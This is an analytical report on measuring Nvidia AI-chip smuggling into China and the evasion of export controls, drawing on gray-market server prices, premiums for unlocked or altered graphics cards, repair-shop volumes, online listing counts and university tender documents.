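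Prices rose even faster in the autumn. Caijing's sources said dealers in Shenzhen were asking more than 15 million yuan for a B300 server in September and at least 17 million on October 10. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a price of $2.8 million on November 9. Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million.

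The South China Morning Post put the black-market price of an Nvidia server in China at $3 million, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. Resellers in Shenzhen told the newspaper that they had run out of B300 servers and that buyers had to settle for older chips.

| Date of price | B300 server in China | Multiple of $550,000 | Multiple of $400,000 |
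|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $0.59 million | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| April 2026 | $1.02 million | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| October 10, 2026 | $2.53 million | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| November 9, 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| November 26, 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Early December 2026 | $3.0 million | 5.5 | 7.5 |

### Which US price?

The table has two columns of multiples because Reuters and the Financial Times used different US prices. Reuters' sources said a B300 server cost about $550,000 in the US, while the Financial Times gave about $400,000 for the DGX B300. The June price of $1.1 million is twice the Reuters figure, a 100% premium, or 2.75 times the Financial Times figure, a 175% premium.

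Both US prices may be accurate, because several manufacturers build B300 servers, with different amounts of memory and different bulk discounts. Ferreira describes $3.4 million as five to six times the US price, which implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000.

The US price also changes over time. If each Chinese price is compared with the US price that Reuters gave for the same date, the premium rose from about 17% in late 2025 to 86% in April. The premium therefore grew fivefold while the Chinese price rose by 75%. If both Chinese prices are compared with $400,000 instead, the premium rose from 46% to 156%, a little more than threefold. An official who wanted to show that a crackdown was working could cite the fivefold increase without saying anything false.

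Taxes and service can also distort the comparison. A purchase contract that Caijing saw in September set a price of 10.3 million yuan per server, including tax. Without the 13% value-added tax on ordinary imports to mainland China, the price would be about 9.1 million yuan. US quotes usually leave out sales tax. A smuggled server is also a worse product, because Nvidia won't repair or support it.

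The 50% premium on H200 servers in January has a similar problem. Lahiri doesn't say what price the premium is measured against, but it may be the official Chinese price of about 1.5 million yuan for eight H200s. That price was for a module holding the chips, while a complete server also needs processors, memory and a case, so part of the supposed premium may have paid for those.

### Asking prices and actual sales

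Most published figures are dealers' quotes, many of which never lead to a sale. Caijing followed a broker it calls Zhou Zijie, who spent almost two months in Shenzhen looking for B300 servers without completing a deal. One night Zhou went to a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 people waiting outside. Everyone he asked was a middleman like him. In such a market, many people may quote prices for the same server, or for one that doesn't exist.

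Zhou came closest to a deal with a company that said it had one B300 server in stock. The company would sell it only to a buyer who also signed a contract for eight more to be delivered later, so the price of the single server was only part of what the buyer would have had to pay.

Prices for immediate and later delivery can also differ widely. The September contract, at 10.3 million yuan per server, promised delivery in four to eight weeks. Dealers that month were asking more than 15 million yuan for servers available immediately, so two accurate price reports could have differed by almost 50%.

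Part of the difference is the value of getting a server immediately, but buyers also pay less for a promise that the seller may break. In Zhou's example, a dealer agrees to sell a server for 7 million yuan, but the price has risen to 13 million by the time it arrives. The dealer can pay a 30% penalty, sell to someone else and still be 3.9 million yuan better off. Zhou says that the servers available for immediate sale come from broken contracts of this kind.

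A few desperate buyers may also set the published price while most chips sell for less. One of Caijing's sources said suppliers using what he called formal channels accepted only orders of 128 servers or more. A company placing such an order probably paid a different price from someone buying a single server in Shenzhen.

Legal rental markets have better data. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index for the H100, A100 and B200 that averages prices from many cloud companies and marketplaces. The index is designed not to jump just because the mix of sellers has changed. A price series pieced together from news reports could jump for that reason, since Reuters relied on four anonymous sources in April and other journalists spoke to other dealers in the autumn.

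### Did the Super Micro prosecution raise prices?

On March 19, 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert servers to China. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) says the spring price surge "traces directly" to this arrest. It took its prices from Reuters, where Pan and colleagues gave a more cautious account. Their sources said that prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply after the gray market came under pressure. The sources also mentioned strong demand and uncertainty about the H200.

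Enforcement had tightened before the arrest. Traders told the Financial Times that supplies shrank after US investigations intensified in late 2025, and that Taiwan and Malaysia had introduced stricter controls, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. Even if enforcement caused the whole price rise, the arrest would explain only part of it.

Demand grew over the same months. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, which Pan and colleagues cite, found that use of models from the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba in February and March was as much as six or seven times its December level. The B300 is among the best chips for serving those models. H200s might have met some of this demand, but none had reached China yet.

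Computing power was getting scarcer outside China too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices had recovered and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

Comparing the price rises in the two countries can remove some of this worldwide growth. The US price of a B300 server rose by about 10% between late 2025 and April, while the Chinese price rose by 75%. Dividing 1.75 by 1.10 gives a rise of about 59% in China relative to the US. The arrest doesn't explain all of that rise either, because the growth of Chinese AI companies and the missing H200s also contributed to it. Some of the worldwide growth may also remain in the figure, since US suppliers can respond to a shortage with waiting lists instead of higher prices.

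By June the price of a DGX B300 had doubled, but an A100 server cost three times as much as in late 2025. Super Micro's alleged scheme involved newer chips, so losing that supply wouldn't directly make A100s scarcer. It could have done so indirectly, if buyers who couldn't get B300s bought A100s instead. Growing demand for AI would also have raised both prices, so comparing them doesn't establish whether the lost supply contributed.

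Daily prices from the weeks around March 19 would be a much better test than the Reuters series, which has only two points, in late 2025 and late April. A sudden jump after the arrest, with US rents steady, would be strong evidence that the arrest had frightened smugglers. The arrest probably contributed, since people in the industry thought so and the order of events fits, but The Next Web's claim goes well beyond this evidence.

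### Comparing rents in China and abroad

Rents are a better guide than sale prices to how scarce computing power is, because a buyer may be hoping to resell the server at a higher price, while a renter pays only to use it. In April, a B300 server in China rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, a server bought for 7 million yuan would earn back its price in about 37 months, before electricity and other costs.

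At October's price of 17 million yuan, the server would have to rent for about 460,000 yuan a month to pay for itself as quickly. If October rents were much lower than that, many buyers probably expected prices or rents to keep rising.

The November rule on overseas rentals provided a better test than the arrest, because rents in China and elsewhere moved in opposite directions. B300 rents in China rose almost 10% from mid-November to early December, according to 方. In the US, the hourly rate for a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November. Stan reports that rents also dipped at data centers elsewhere in Asia, some of which were seeking American customers for their spare chips.

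The split suggests that the rule cut Chinese customers off from foreign chips and that they turned to chips in China. If worldwide demand had been the main cause, rents would have moved in the same direction everywhere. However, the fall in US rents is measured from October and may have begun before the rule.

The change in rents makes smuggling more attractive. A B300 now rents for more in China and less in Malaysia than it did a few weeks earlier, so the owner of an idle server in Malaysia has a reason to sell it to someone who will move it to China. The change is not a sign that smuggling had increased, because most of the overseas rentals were legal until November.

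### Evidence from illegal drugs

Economists have studied how enforcement affects prices in the drug trade for much longer than in the chip trade. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) point out that cocaine and heroin became much cheaper in the United States over about 25 years, even though a dealer's risk of imprisonment rose at least fivefold. In theory, tougher enforcement should have raised prices, because dealers charge more when they face a greater risk of prison or of losing their goods.

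In *Does Tougher Enforcement Make Drugs More Expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research and concluded that prohibition itself keeps drug prices far above what they would be in a legal market. They found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices further, but warned that the studies were few and had serious weaknesses. A premium on gray-market chips may therefore show that export controls have some effect without showing that the latest crackdown added to it.

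Enforcement can raise prices sharply when it hits a concentrated source of supply. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a 1995 US government action against suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The price of the drug tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half.

The hospital figures roughly indicate how much of the drug people were using. If growing demand had caused the price rise, admissions should have gone up. A regulator assessing chip smuggling needs a similar measure of quantity, such as a count of servers that have gone missing after export.

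The price of methamphetamine returned to its old level within four months, but purity and hospital admissions took up to 18 months to approach their old levels. Anyone tracking only the price would have concluded much too early that the market had recovered.

Drug researchers have also had trouble measuring prices, even with records of actual purchases. *Should the DEA's STRIDE Data Be Used for Economic Analyses of Markets for Illegal Drugs?* (Horowitz, 2001) compared cocaine purchases by federal agents and local police in Washington, D.C., and found that the two sets showed inconsistent price trends. Prices from brokers in Shenzhen, many of whom have nothing to sell, are probably even less reliable.

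Nearly all smuggled chips come from a single company and its partners, and smugglers can't make their own, so the chips resemble the methamphetamine chemicals in this respect. But a methamphetamine shortage soon reduces use of the drug, while servers already in China keep running even when smuggled B300s are scarce.

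## What would a premium for unlocked or modified chips show?

If a future rule required AI chips to have built-in limits, or locks, a regulator could compare the prices of locked and unlocked versions of the same chip. A premium for the unlocked version would show that the lock still restricts some buyers. The premium would be a poor measure of how many locks people had broken, because it would disappear once unlocking became easy.

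Nobody has yet documented a premium for unlocked or modified versions of an AI chip that enforces a limit on its own use. The best evidence comes from graphics cards that Nvidia locked for business reasons.

### Forbidden, unlocked and altered

News stories about "banned" or "modified" Nvidia chips may refer to any of three products.

A forbidden chip is an ordinary chip whose location or owner the rules don't allow, such as a smuggled B300 in Shenzhen.

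An unlocked chip is one that its owner may lawfully have, but whose built-in limit someone has removed. Removing the limit is evasion only if a chip rule required that limit.

An altered card is a consumer graphics card that a workshop has physically rebuilt for AI work, usually by adding memory. The technology site TweakTown describes RTX 4080 gaming cards on sale in China with 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory instead of the original 16. The extra memory lets the card hold a larger AI model, but it doesn't increase how fast the card calculates or moves data to and from memory. BIS used those two speeds to define which chips its January rule covered. Adding memory also doesn't remove any limit on use, so it may not break any rule.

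A card can be both illegally exported and modified. If someone smuggles an RTX 4090 into China and a workshop then doubles its memory, only the smuggling violates US export controls.

### Why the premium has a ceiling

A buyer won't pay more for an unlocked chip than the lifted limit is worth to them. They also won't pay more than it would cost to buy a locked chip and have someone unlock it. So:

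highest premium = the smaller of the value of lifting the limit and the cost of unlocking

The cost of unlocking includes the risks of ruining the chip and getting caught. The prices in the following table are invented, and a locked chip costs $20,000 in every case.

| Situation | Value of lifting the limit | Cost of unlocking | Highest premium | Unlocked chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lock holds | $8,000 | Nobody can do it | No unlocked chips to price | None |
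| A few workshops can unlock chips | $8,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Some |
| Many workshops compete | $8,000 | $500 | $500 | Many |
| Anyone can unlock a chip for free | $8,000 | $0 | $0 | Possibly all |
| Buyers don't need what the lock prevents | $0 | $5,000 | $0 | None |

When workshops start competing, the premium falls by 90% while evasion grows, so a falling premium is not evidence that the rule is working. A premium of zero is ambiguous too, because it could mean that nobody wants to break the rule or that everybody already has. The premium also misses any company that unlocks its own chips and never sells them.

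The premium means something different if chips without the lock are legally on sale, as they probably would be under any new rule, because millions already exist. Buyers might then pay up to $8,000 extra for an older chip even if nobody had broken a lock. In that market, a high premium would suggest that the lock was working, and a sudden fall would suggest that someone had broken it.

### What happens to the price of locked chips

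Once unlocking is free, a locked chip is nearly as good as an unlocked one, so the locked chip's price should rise. That seems to have happened to an old Nvidia card, the CMP 170HX, in the summer of 2026.

Nvidia released the CMP 170HX in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency. It is a cut-down A100 whose firmware, the software built into the card, disables most of the memory and reduces the computing speed. Nvidia imposed these limits for commercial reasons, before the October 2022 export controls. Used cards sold for $100 to $200 until a free tool appeared that could restore much of the memory. By August 8, sellers were asking $1,500 to $2,200 for cards that were still locked, according to *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (MPAK, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reports some listings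 at $1,200 to $2,000.

These are asking prices, and they may not have been typical. Ten days after the Russian report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* still called the CMP 170HX a $250 card. It also mentioned a memory shortage and very high prices for other graphics cards, which would have made the card's locked memory more valuable than usual.

An unlocked CMP 170HX might sell for more than a locked one even though anyone can remove the lock with a free tool. Nvidia made these cards from chips that had failed the quality tests for the A100, so some of the disabled memory is faulty. Digital Citizen explains that some cards can reach 64 GB, but that 32 or 40 GB may be more realistic for many. A buyer might therefore pay a premium for a card that someone had already unlocked and tested, to be certain how much of its memory works.

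### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The mining limit that Nvidia put on its gaming cards in 2021 is the best historical test, because limited and unlimited versions of the same card were on sale together. At the time, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by using graphics cards to do huge numbers of repetitive calculations called hashes, and these miners competed with gamers for scarce cards. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that Nvidia's software for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed.

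The limit had little effect on other uses. In a test that TechPowerUp (2021) reported, a limited RTX 3060 reached about 21 million hashes per second but ran games as well as an unlimited one.

In late May 2021, Nvidia began shipping versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti with limited mining speed. It had originally sold all three cards without the limit. Nvidia's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* explains that the new cards carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label. Mining and buying an older card were both legal, so any premium for the older cards was for a legal, unlocked product.

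The limit lasted about a year. Nvidia briefly disabled it on the RTX 3060 by publishing the wrong driver, the software that runs the card. By August 2021, mining programs could recover about 70% of a limited card's full speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on every limited model except two, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). An RTX 3080 Ti went from 85–88 million hashes per second to 117 million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Later that month, NiceHash restored the remaining two models to 90% of full speed.

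Resale prices showed a premium while the limit was partly broken. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), which reprints older price surveys, put it at about 10–20% in November 2021. Most eBay buyers were probably still miners. An RTX 3080 sold for $1,720 on average that month, so the premium was very roughly $170 to $340.

That premium is plausible given what the limit still cost a miner. In December, even the best card for mining, the RTX 3090, earned less than $6 a day. A miner limited to 70% of that would lose less than $1.80 a day, so the premium would have taken at least three to six months to earn back.

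But the premium was hard to measure even then. Tom's Hardware had struggled to separate the two versions in its October survey because many listings didn't say which one the seller had. The 10–20% figure was therefore probably an impression from looking at listings rather than a calculated average.

The premium may have started to disappear before NiceHash fully defeated the limit. In an undated forum post, a user called legcramp agreed that limited and unlimited RTX 3080s now cost the same. The explanation offered was that Ethereum mining might end before a card paid for itself. The post also mentions a $100 difference on the RTX 3060 Ti, at $800 and $900. Those prices suggest the post dates from early 2022, since the card's average price was $1,007 in December 2021 and $424 the following August. One forum post is weak evidence, and $100 on an $800 card is still within the earlier 10–20%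 range.

Price records go back further for two similar cards. The RTX 3090 never had the mining limit, while the RTX 3080 Ti had it from the start. The prices below are eBay averages from the 2021 surveys and from Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*.

| Period | RTX 3090 (unlimited) | RTX 3080 Ti (limited) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $2,737 | $1,829 | 50% |
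| November 2021 | $2,936 | $1,895 | 55% |
| December 2021 | $2,918 | $1,992 | 46% |
| August 2022 | $957 | $836 | 14% |
| September 1–14, 2022 | $897 | $766 | 17% |

The 3090 also has more memory, so part of the difference had nothing to do with mining. Still, most of the difference disappeared between December and August. The full unlock in May could explain this, because it made the 3080 Ti almost as good for mining as the 3090.

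The end of Ethereum mining could explain the shrinking price difference equally well. Ethereum stopped using mining in mid-September 2022, a change that had been expected for months. Removing the limit was then worth nothing, because Ethereum could no longer be mined. Most cards could earn less than 50 cents a day mining other currencies. The price difference would probably have shrunk even if nobody had broken the limit.

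The limited card's price helps a little in choosing between these explanations. The 3080 Ti lost more than 60% of its value between December 2021 and September 2022, even though unlocking should make a limited card more valuable, as it did with the CMP 170HX. Falling demand clearly outweighed any gain from the unlock, but the prices don't show how large that gain was.

The premium was also a poor guide to how many people were mining. Notebookcheck, citing interviews by PCMag, reports that miners bought limited cards during the shortage. A fast card with the limit could still earn more than a slow one without it. A lock on AI chips might fail in the same way, with some buyers paying a premium for unlocked chips while many others do the forbidden work more slowly on locked ones.

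### Altered cards in China

The trade in altered cards grew after the US restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China in 2023. Chinese factories took apart 4090s and rebuilt them for AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. Some of those cards had reportedly arrived before the ban. The price of an ordinary 4090 in China rose above $2,700.

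Workshops have since moved on to other models, including the RTX 4090D, a version that Nvidia made for China. These are some of the prices that TweakTown and Tom's Hardware have reported:

| Altered card | Memory after alteration | Price |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 22 GB | About $500 on eBay |
| RTX 4080 Super | 32 GB | About 9,200 yuan in 2025 |
| RTX 4080 | 32 GB | Over 10,000 yuan (about $1,480) in 2026 |
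| RTX 4090 | 48 GB | $3,400 |
| RTX 4090D | 48 GB | 20,000–40,000 yuan ($2,735–5,470) in 2025 |

Buyers of these cards are mainly paying for memory. An earlier TweakTown report, *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*, puts the price of an altered 4090D at about $2,500, when Nvidia's own 48 GB workstation card cost $7,000. Nvidia charges far more for memory on its professional cards, so a workshop can make money by adding memory to a gaming card. It could do so even if there were no export controls, and the altered 2080 Ti also sells on eBay.

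The trade doesn't always indicate a shortage either. In 2025, some sellers were Chinese data centers with too many cards. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports that these data centers needed to use more than 70–75% of their capacity to make a profit but were using less than 20%. Some companies sold cards to pay off the loans they had bought them with.

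By 2026 cards were scarce, but US export controls were only one possible cause. Mujtaba reports in *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* that China was refusing import permits for that card, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Cards were also scarce in the United States, where the cheapest RTX 5090s cost more than $5,000 in September, compared with $1,999 at launch, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). The worldwide memory shortage also makes an altered card more expensive to produce.

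A high price for an altered card therefore suggests that people want more memory for AI than they can get cheaply. It doesn't show whether anyone has broken a limit on use, because the workshop added hardware and left the card's other functions alone. Altered cards might even reduce smuggling a little, if buyers who can get them no longer need forbidden chips.

### The repair trade

Repair shops are better evidence of forbidden chips than altered cards are. In July 2025 about a dozen companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story. Two of them, both in Shenzhen, said they mostly repaired H100s. The US had banned H100 sales to China before the chip launched, so a steady business in repairing them means many had got past the controls.

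One of the firms had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it expanded into AI chips in late 2024. It handled up to 500 AI chips a month and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. The other could repair about 200 a month. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* reports that the larger firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. A black-market H100 cost far more, at $45,000 to $53,000.

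At full capacity, the two firms could repair about 8,400 chips a year. If 5% of chips needed repair each year and these firms did all the work, China would have had about 168,000 such chips. At 10%, it would have had half as many. Neither rate comes from data. The repair count also includes A100s, some of which Chinese companies had bought legally before the ban, and leaves out other repair firms. But the number of repairs, unlike a premium, has some connection to the number of chips.

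### Has anyone unlocked an AI chip with a limit on use?

The closest example on sale may be the RTX 5090D, another gaming card that Nvidia made for China. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays claims from a single user of the Chinese forum Chiphell that the card's software restricts performance within three seconds of detecting certain AI work or cryptocurrency mining, and that it won't work together with other cards. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* predicted a restriction similar to the old mining limit and expressed doubt that it would hold.

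There seem to be no reports of a premium for an unlocked 5090D. Perhaps nobody has removed the limit, or those who have aren't selling their cards. Unlocking may also be worth little to most buyers, since generative AI reportedly runs normally on the locked card. Companies that want to link many cards would have more to gain, but they might choose altered 4090s or smuggled B300s instead.

The older 4090D shows how a limit can fail without creating a premium. According to Tom's Hardware, owners could restore the performance Nvidia had removed themselves. Buyers therefore had little reason to pay extra for a card that someone else had already unlocked.

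## What do online listings and tender documents measure?

Online listings are a good guide to which restricted chips people can buy in China and roughly when each model became available. Tender documents, in which public institutions invite bids and announce the winners, identify some of the buyers. Neither reliably measures how many chips have arrived, because dealers advertise chips they don't have and many of the largest sales never appear online.

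### Why sellers advertise openly

A dealer in Shenzhen who resells a smuggled server has generally not broken Chinese law. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), based on weeks of travel through Hong Kong, Shenzhen and other cities, describes the trade in China as "just a market". Several people the reporters met used the same idiom, "open one eye, close one eye", meaning to turn a blind eye.

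Beijing has since tightened its own rules, but the reported measures cover purchases and imports rather than resale. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Customs officers had previously done little to stop chip imports if the importer paid the duties, but that autumn they began checking shipments for the RTX Pro 6000D and the H20. They later extended the checks to all advanced chips, partly to catch chips smuggled in breach of US controls, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*.

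A dealer whose servers got past these checks has more reason to be discreet. But the measures don't ban the sale of servers already in the country, and B300 servers were still for sale in Shenzhen in November 2026. One vendor there told a reporter that he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan.

### Counts of sellers in 2024

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal identified about 70 sellers openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. Its reporters verified 25 of them, according to CNAS. The following month, representatives of 11 companies told The New York Times that they sold or transported banned chips, and the newspaper found dozens more businesses offering them online. The Information interviewed eight smugglers, along with Nvidia employees and authorized distributors, but didn't count sellers.

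The interviews are better evidence than the counts. Even if the 45 sellers that the Journal didn't verify were all frauds, the other 25 would show that the trade existed. In its own search, CNAS found about as many sellers as the Journal did, but thought the true number might be half or double that. Some sellers might have no chips, some might run several shops, and others might not advertise.

Knowing how many sellers appeared in both searches would help estimate the total number of sellers. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If two searches each found 70 sellers and 35 were on both lists, the same method would give a total of 70 × 70 ÷ 35 = 140, or about 82 if 60 were on both. The method assumes that every seller is equally likely to be found, so it would still miss anyone who sells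 only to people they know.

### How CNAS got to 100,000 chips

CNAS ran automated searches of Taobao and JD.com, two large Chinese online marketplaces, and Baidu Tieba, a Chinese discussion forum where people also buy and sell. They searched only for H100 and H200 products, then checked each result by hand to see whether the seller claimed to have restricted chips. They found 132 listings. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba also said how much stock they had.

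| Type of listing | Number of listings | Average claimed stock | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 57 | 1,200 GPUs | 68,400 GPUs |
| Individual cards | 75 | 400 GPUs | 30,000 GPUs |
| Total | 132 | | 98,400 GPUs |

This multiplication gives almost exactly CNAS's reported total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. It applies the averages from Baidu Tieba to listings on all three sites, including the many whose sellers gave no figure. Sellers with a lot of stock have more reason to mention it, so those who gave no figure probably had less.

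One large claim can also dominate an average. If nine sellers have 100 GPUs each and a tenth claims 11,100, the average is 1,200.

The claimed stock is also hard to believe because of its value. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the chips in the average server listing would be worth $60 million. Few people with that much stock would look for customers on a public forum. I suspect many sellers were stating how many chips they thought a supplier could get for them. Delivery took weeks in 2024, which would make sense if dealers ordered servers only after finding a buyer.

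A Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. That estimate covers every H100 in the country, while the listings behind the CNAS total cover only those for sale, so the founder's estimate doesn't support the CNAS total. If both numbers were close to 100,000, nearly every H100 in China would have been for sale and hardly any in use.

CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market in smuggled chips exists. Its estimate of total smuggling uses the number of sellers but not the stock they claimed to have.

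### Duplicates, invented stock and private sales

If three brokers advertise each chip, 100,000 advertised chips are about 33,000 real ones. Such duplication is likely because the market has so many middlemen. A broker whom Caijing followed in Shenzhen found 40 or 50 middlemen waiting to see one supposed owner of B300s, and any of them could have advertised that owner's servers.

A seller may also post several listings. CNAS's 132 listings came from roughly 70 sellers, an average of nearly two each. If a seller stated its total stock in two listings, multiplying the stock per listing by the number of listings would count its chips twice.

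Correcting for both duplicates and invented stock gives:

real chips advertised = advertised chips × share that exist ÷ number of advertisers per real chip

Private sales require a correction in the other direction. CNAS thinks its search probably missed the larger deals, because a big buyer can get lower prices and more reliable delivery by negotiating directly with suppliers. The next table starts with 100,000 advertised chips and assumes sellers advertise only a quarter of the real chips they have for sale. All the percentages are invented, since nobody has measured them.

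| Advertisers per real chip | Invented stock | Real chips advertised | Real chips for sale, including privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 0% | 33,000 | 133,000 |
| 3 | 30% | 23,000 | 93,000 |
| 10 | 30% | 7,000 | 28,000 |

In the third row, the errors nearly cancel out and the true number for sale is close to 100,000. The CNAS total could therefore be about right by accident, or several times too high or too low.

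Even a correct total would count only the chips for sale at one moment. Yearly sales would be twelve times that number if dealers sold everything and restocked once a month, but might be close to zero if the chips sat unsold.

### Sales contracts in 2025

The Financial Times had better evidence of quantity in July 2025, because its reporters saw contracts. In *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, Wu and Olcott (2025) based their estimate of more than $1 billion in sales over three months on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people with direct knowledge of the deals.

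Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reports that several distributors began selling B200s in May to companies that supply data centers. Sellers also advertised them on TikTok and RedNote, a Chinese social network, and offered testing and after-sales support. Lee and Li's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* reports that one distributor, Gate of the Era, sold several hundred servers for nearly $400 million.

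At the reported price of $420,000 to $490,000 for a server with eight B200s, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 to 19,000 chips. This conversion is rough because the sales also included other models. Contracts can also count the same server twice, for example when an importer sells it to a distributor, who then sells it to a data-center supplier. And some sellers break their contracts when prices rise, as the B300 trade later showed. Still, a contract is much better evidence than a social media post, because somebody has at least agreed to buy the chips.

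### What universities ask for

Chinese universities and state institutes publish many of their purchasing documents. In 2024, C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, searched more than 100,000 of these documents for The New York Times. It identified 12 state-affiliated organizations that were buying restricted Nvidia chips after the October 2022 controls.

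Its next review covered July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), that universities and research institutions procured in this period. The buyers were in at least six cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Kunming. C4ADS gives four examples:

| Institution | Hardware | Stage |
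|---|---|---|
| Peking University Health Science Centre | Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server | Contract awarded |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 4 A100s | Contract awarded |
| Shanghai Maritime University | 2 A800s and 10 RTX 4090 gaming cards | Tender, not yet awarded |
| Minzu University of China | Facial recognition server | Contract awarded |

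Only the second and third examples name a restricted GPU. The Nvidia switch is also subject to US export controls, but it is used to connect the chips that do the AI calculations.

All 56 chips would fit in seven ordinary servers. The total is small partly because C4ADS (2026) counted only chips named in the documents, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Universities often bought Nvidia GPUs as part of large orders covering many products.

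Some buyers make the chips harder to find. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records and found that American accelerators were frequently disguised inside supposedly "domestic" servers. Military buyers also increasingly rented computing power, and tenders for rentals may not name any chip. Private companies such as DeepSeek generally don't have to publish tenders, so most of the biggest users of AI chips are missing from these records.

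### Requests, awards and deliveries

A purchase goes through at least three stages. The institution requests certain hardware, awards the contract to a supplier, and receives the goods. Public documents are much better evidence of the request and the award than of the delivery.

A request for chips shows only that someone wants them. Bloomberg found at least seven Chinese universities with military or defense ties seeking H200s, but they may never have received any. Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times, reports about 500 attempts by Chinese military units to get Nvidia hardware. The records go back to 2019, so some requests may have come before the US restricted the chips.

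An award is stronger evidence because a supplier has promised to deliver, but The Wire China warns that award notices don't establish that the products arrived. It found that at least 23 Chinese companies listed as Nvidia partners had won contracts since 2022 with military-linked organizations. Many of those organizations were on the Entity List, which names organizations that exporters need a US license to supply. The records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products. One partner won a 3.25 million yuan contract for servers with chips that "match Nvidia specifications", which another company's chips might do. Another partner said none of its military contracts had involved Nvidia hardware.

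C4ADS describes all 56 chips in its total as procured, but Shanghai Maritime University had only asked for its 12. If the total includes those 12, at most 44 chips were under contract.

Even a delivery doesn't always mean someone broke a rule. In April 2024, Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* reported that universities and research institutes had obtained restricted chips through resellers. Reuters identified 11 little-known sellers but couldn't determine whether they had bought the chips before the US tightened its rules in late 2023. Nvidia said the chips in the tenders had been widely available before the restrictions.

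This explanation is more plausible for some chip models than for others. Chinese companies could legally import A800s until late 2023, so the two that Shanghai Maritime University requested could come from old stock. The H100 is more suspicious, because the US had banned its sale to China before it launched. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded contracts for H100s and other Nvidia chips, according to WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese business records. If the suppliers delivered the H100s, someone probably evaded US controls to get them into China.

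### Which changes listings can show

Listings are most useful for tracking which chip models have reached the gray market. In 2023 journalists found dealers selling A100s, usually tens at a time. By 2024 the trade had shifted to H100s, and some brokers were selling thousands. Nvidia launched its Blackwell chips in December 2024, and Chinese distributors were selling B200s by the following May.

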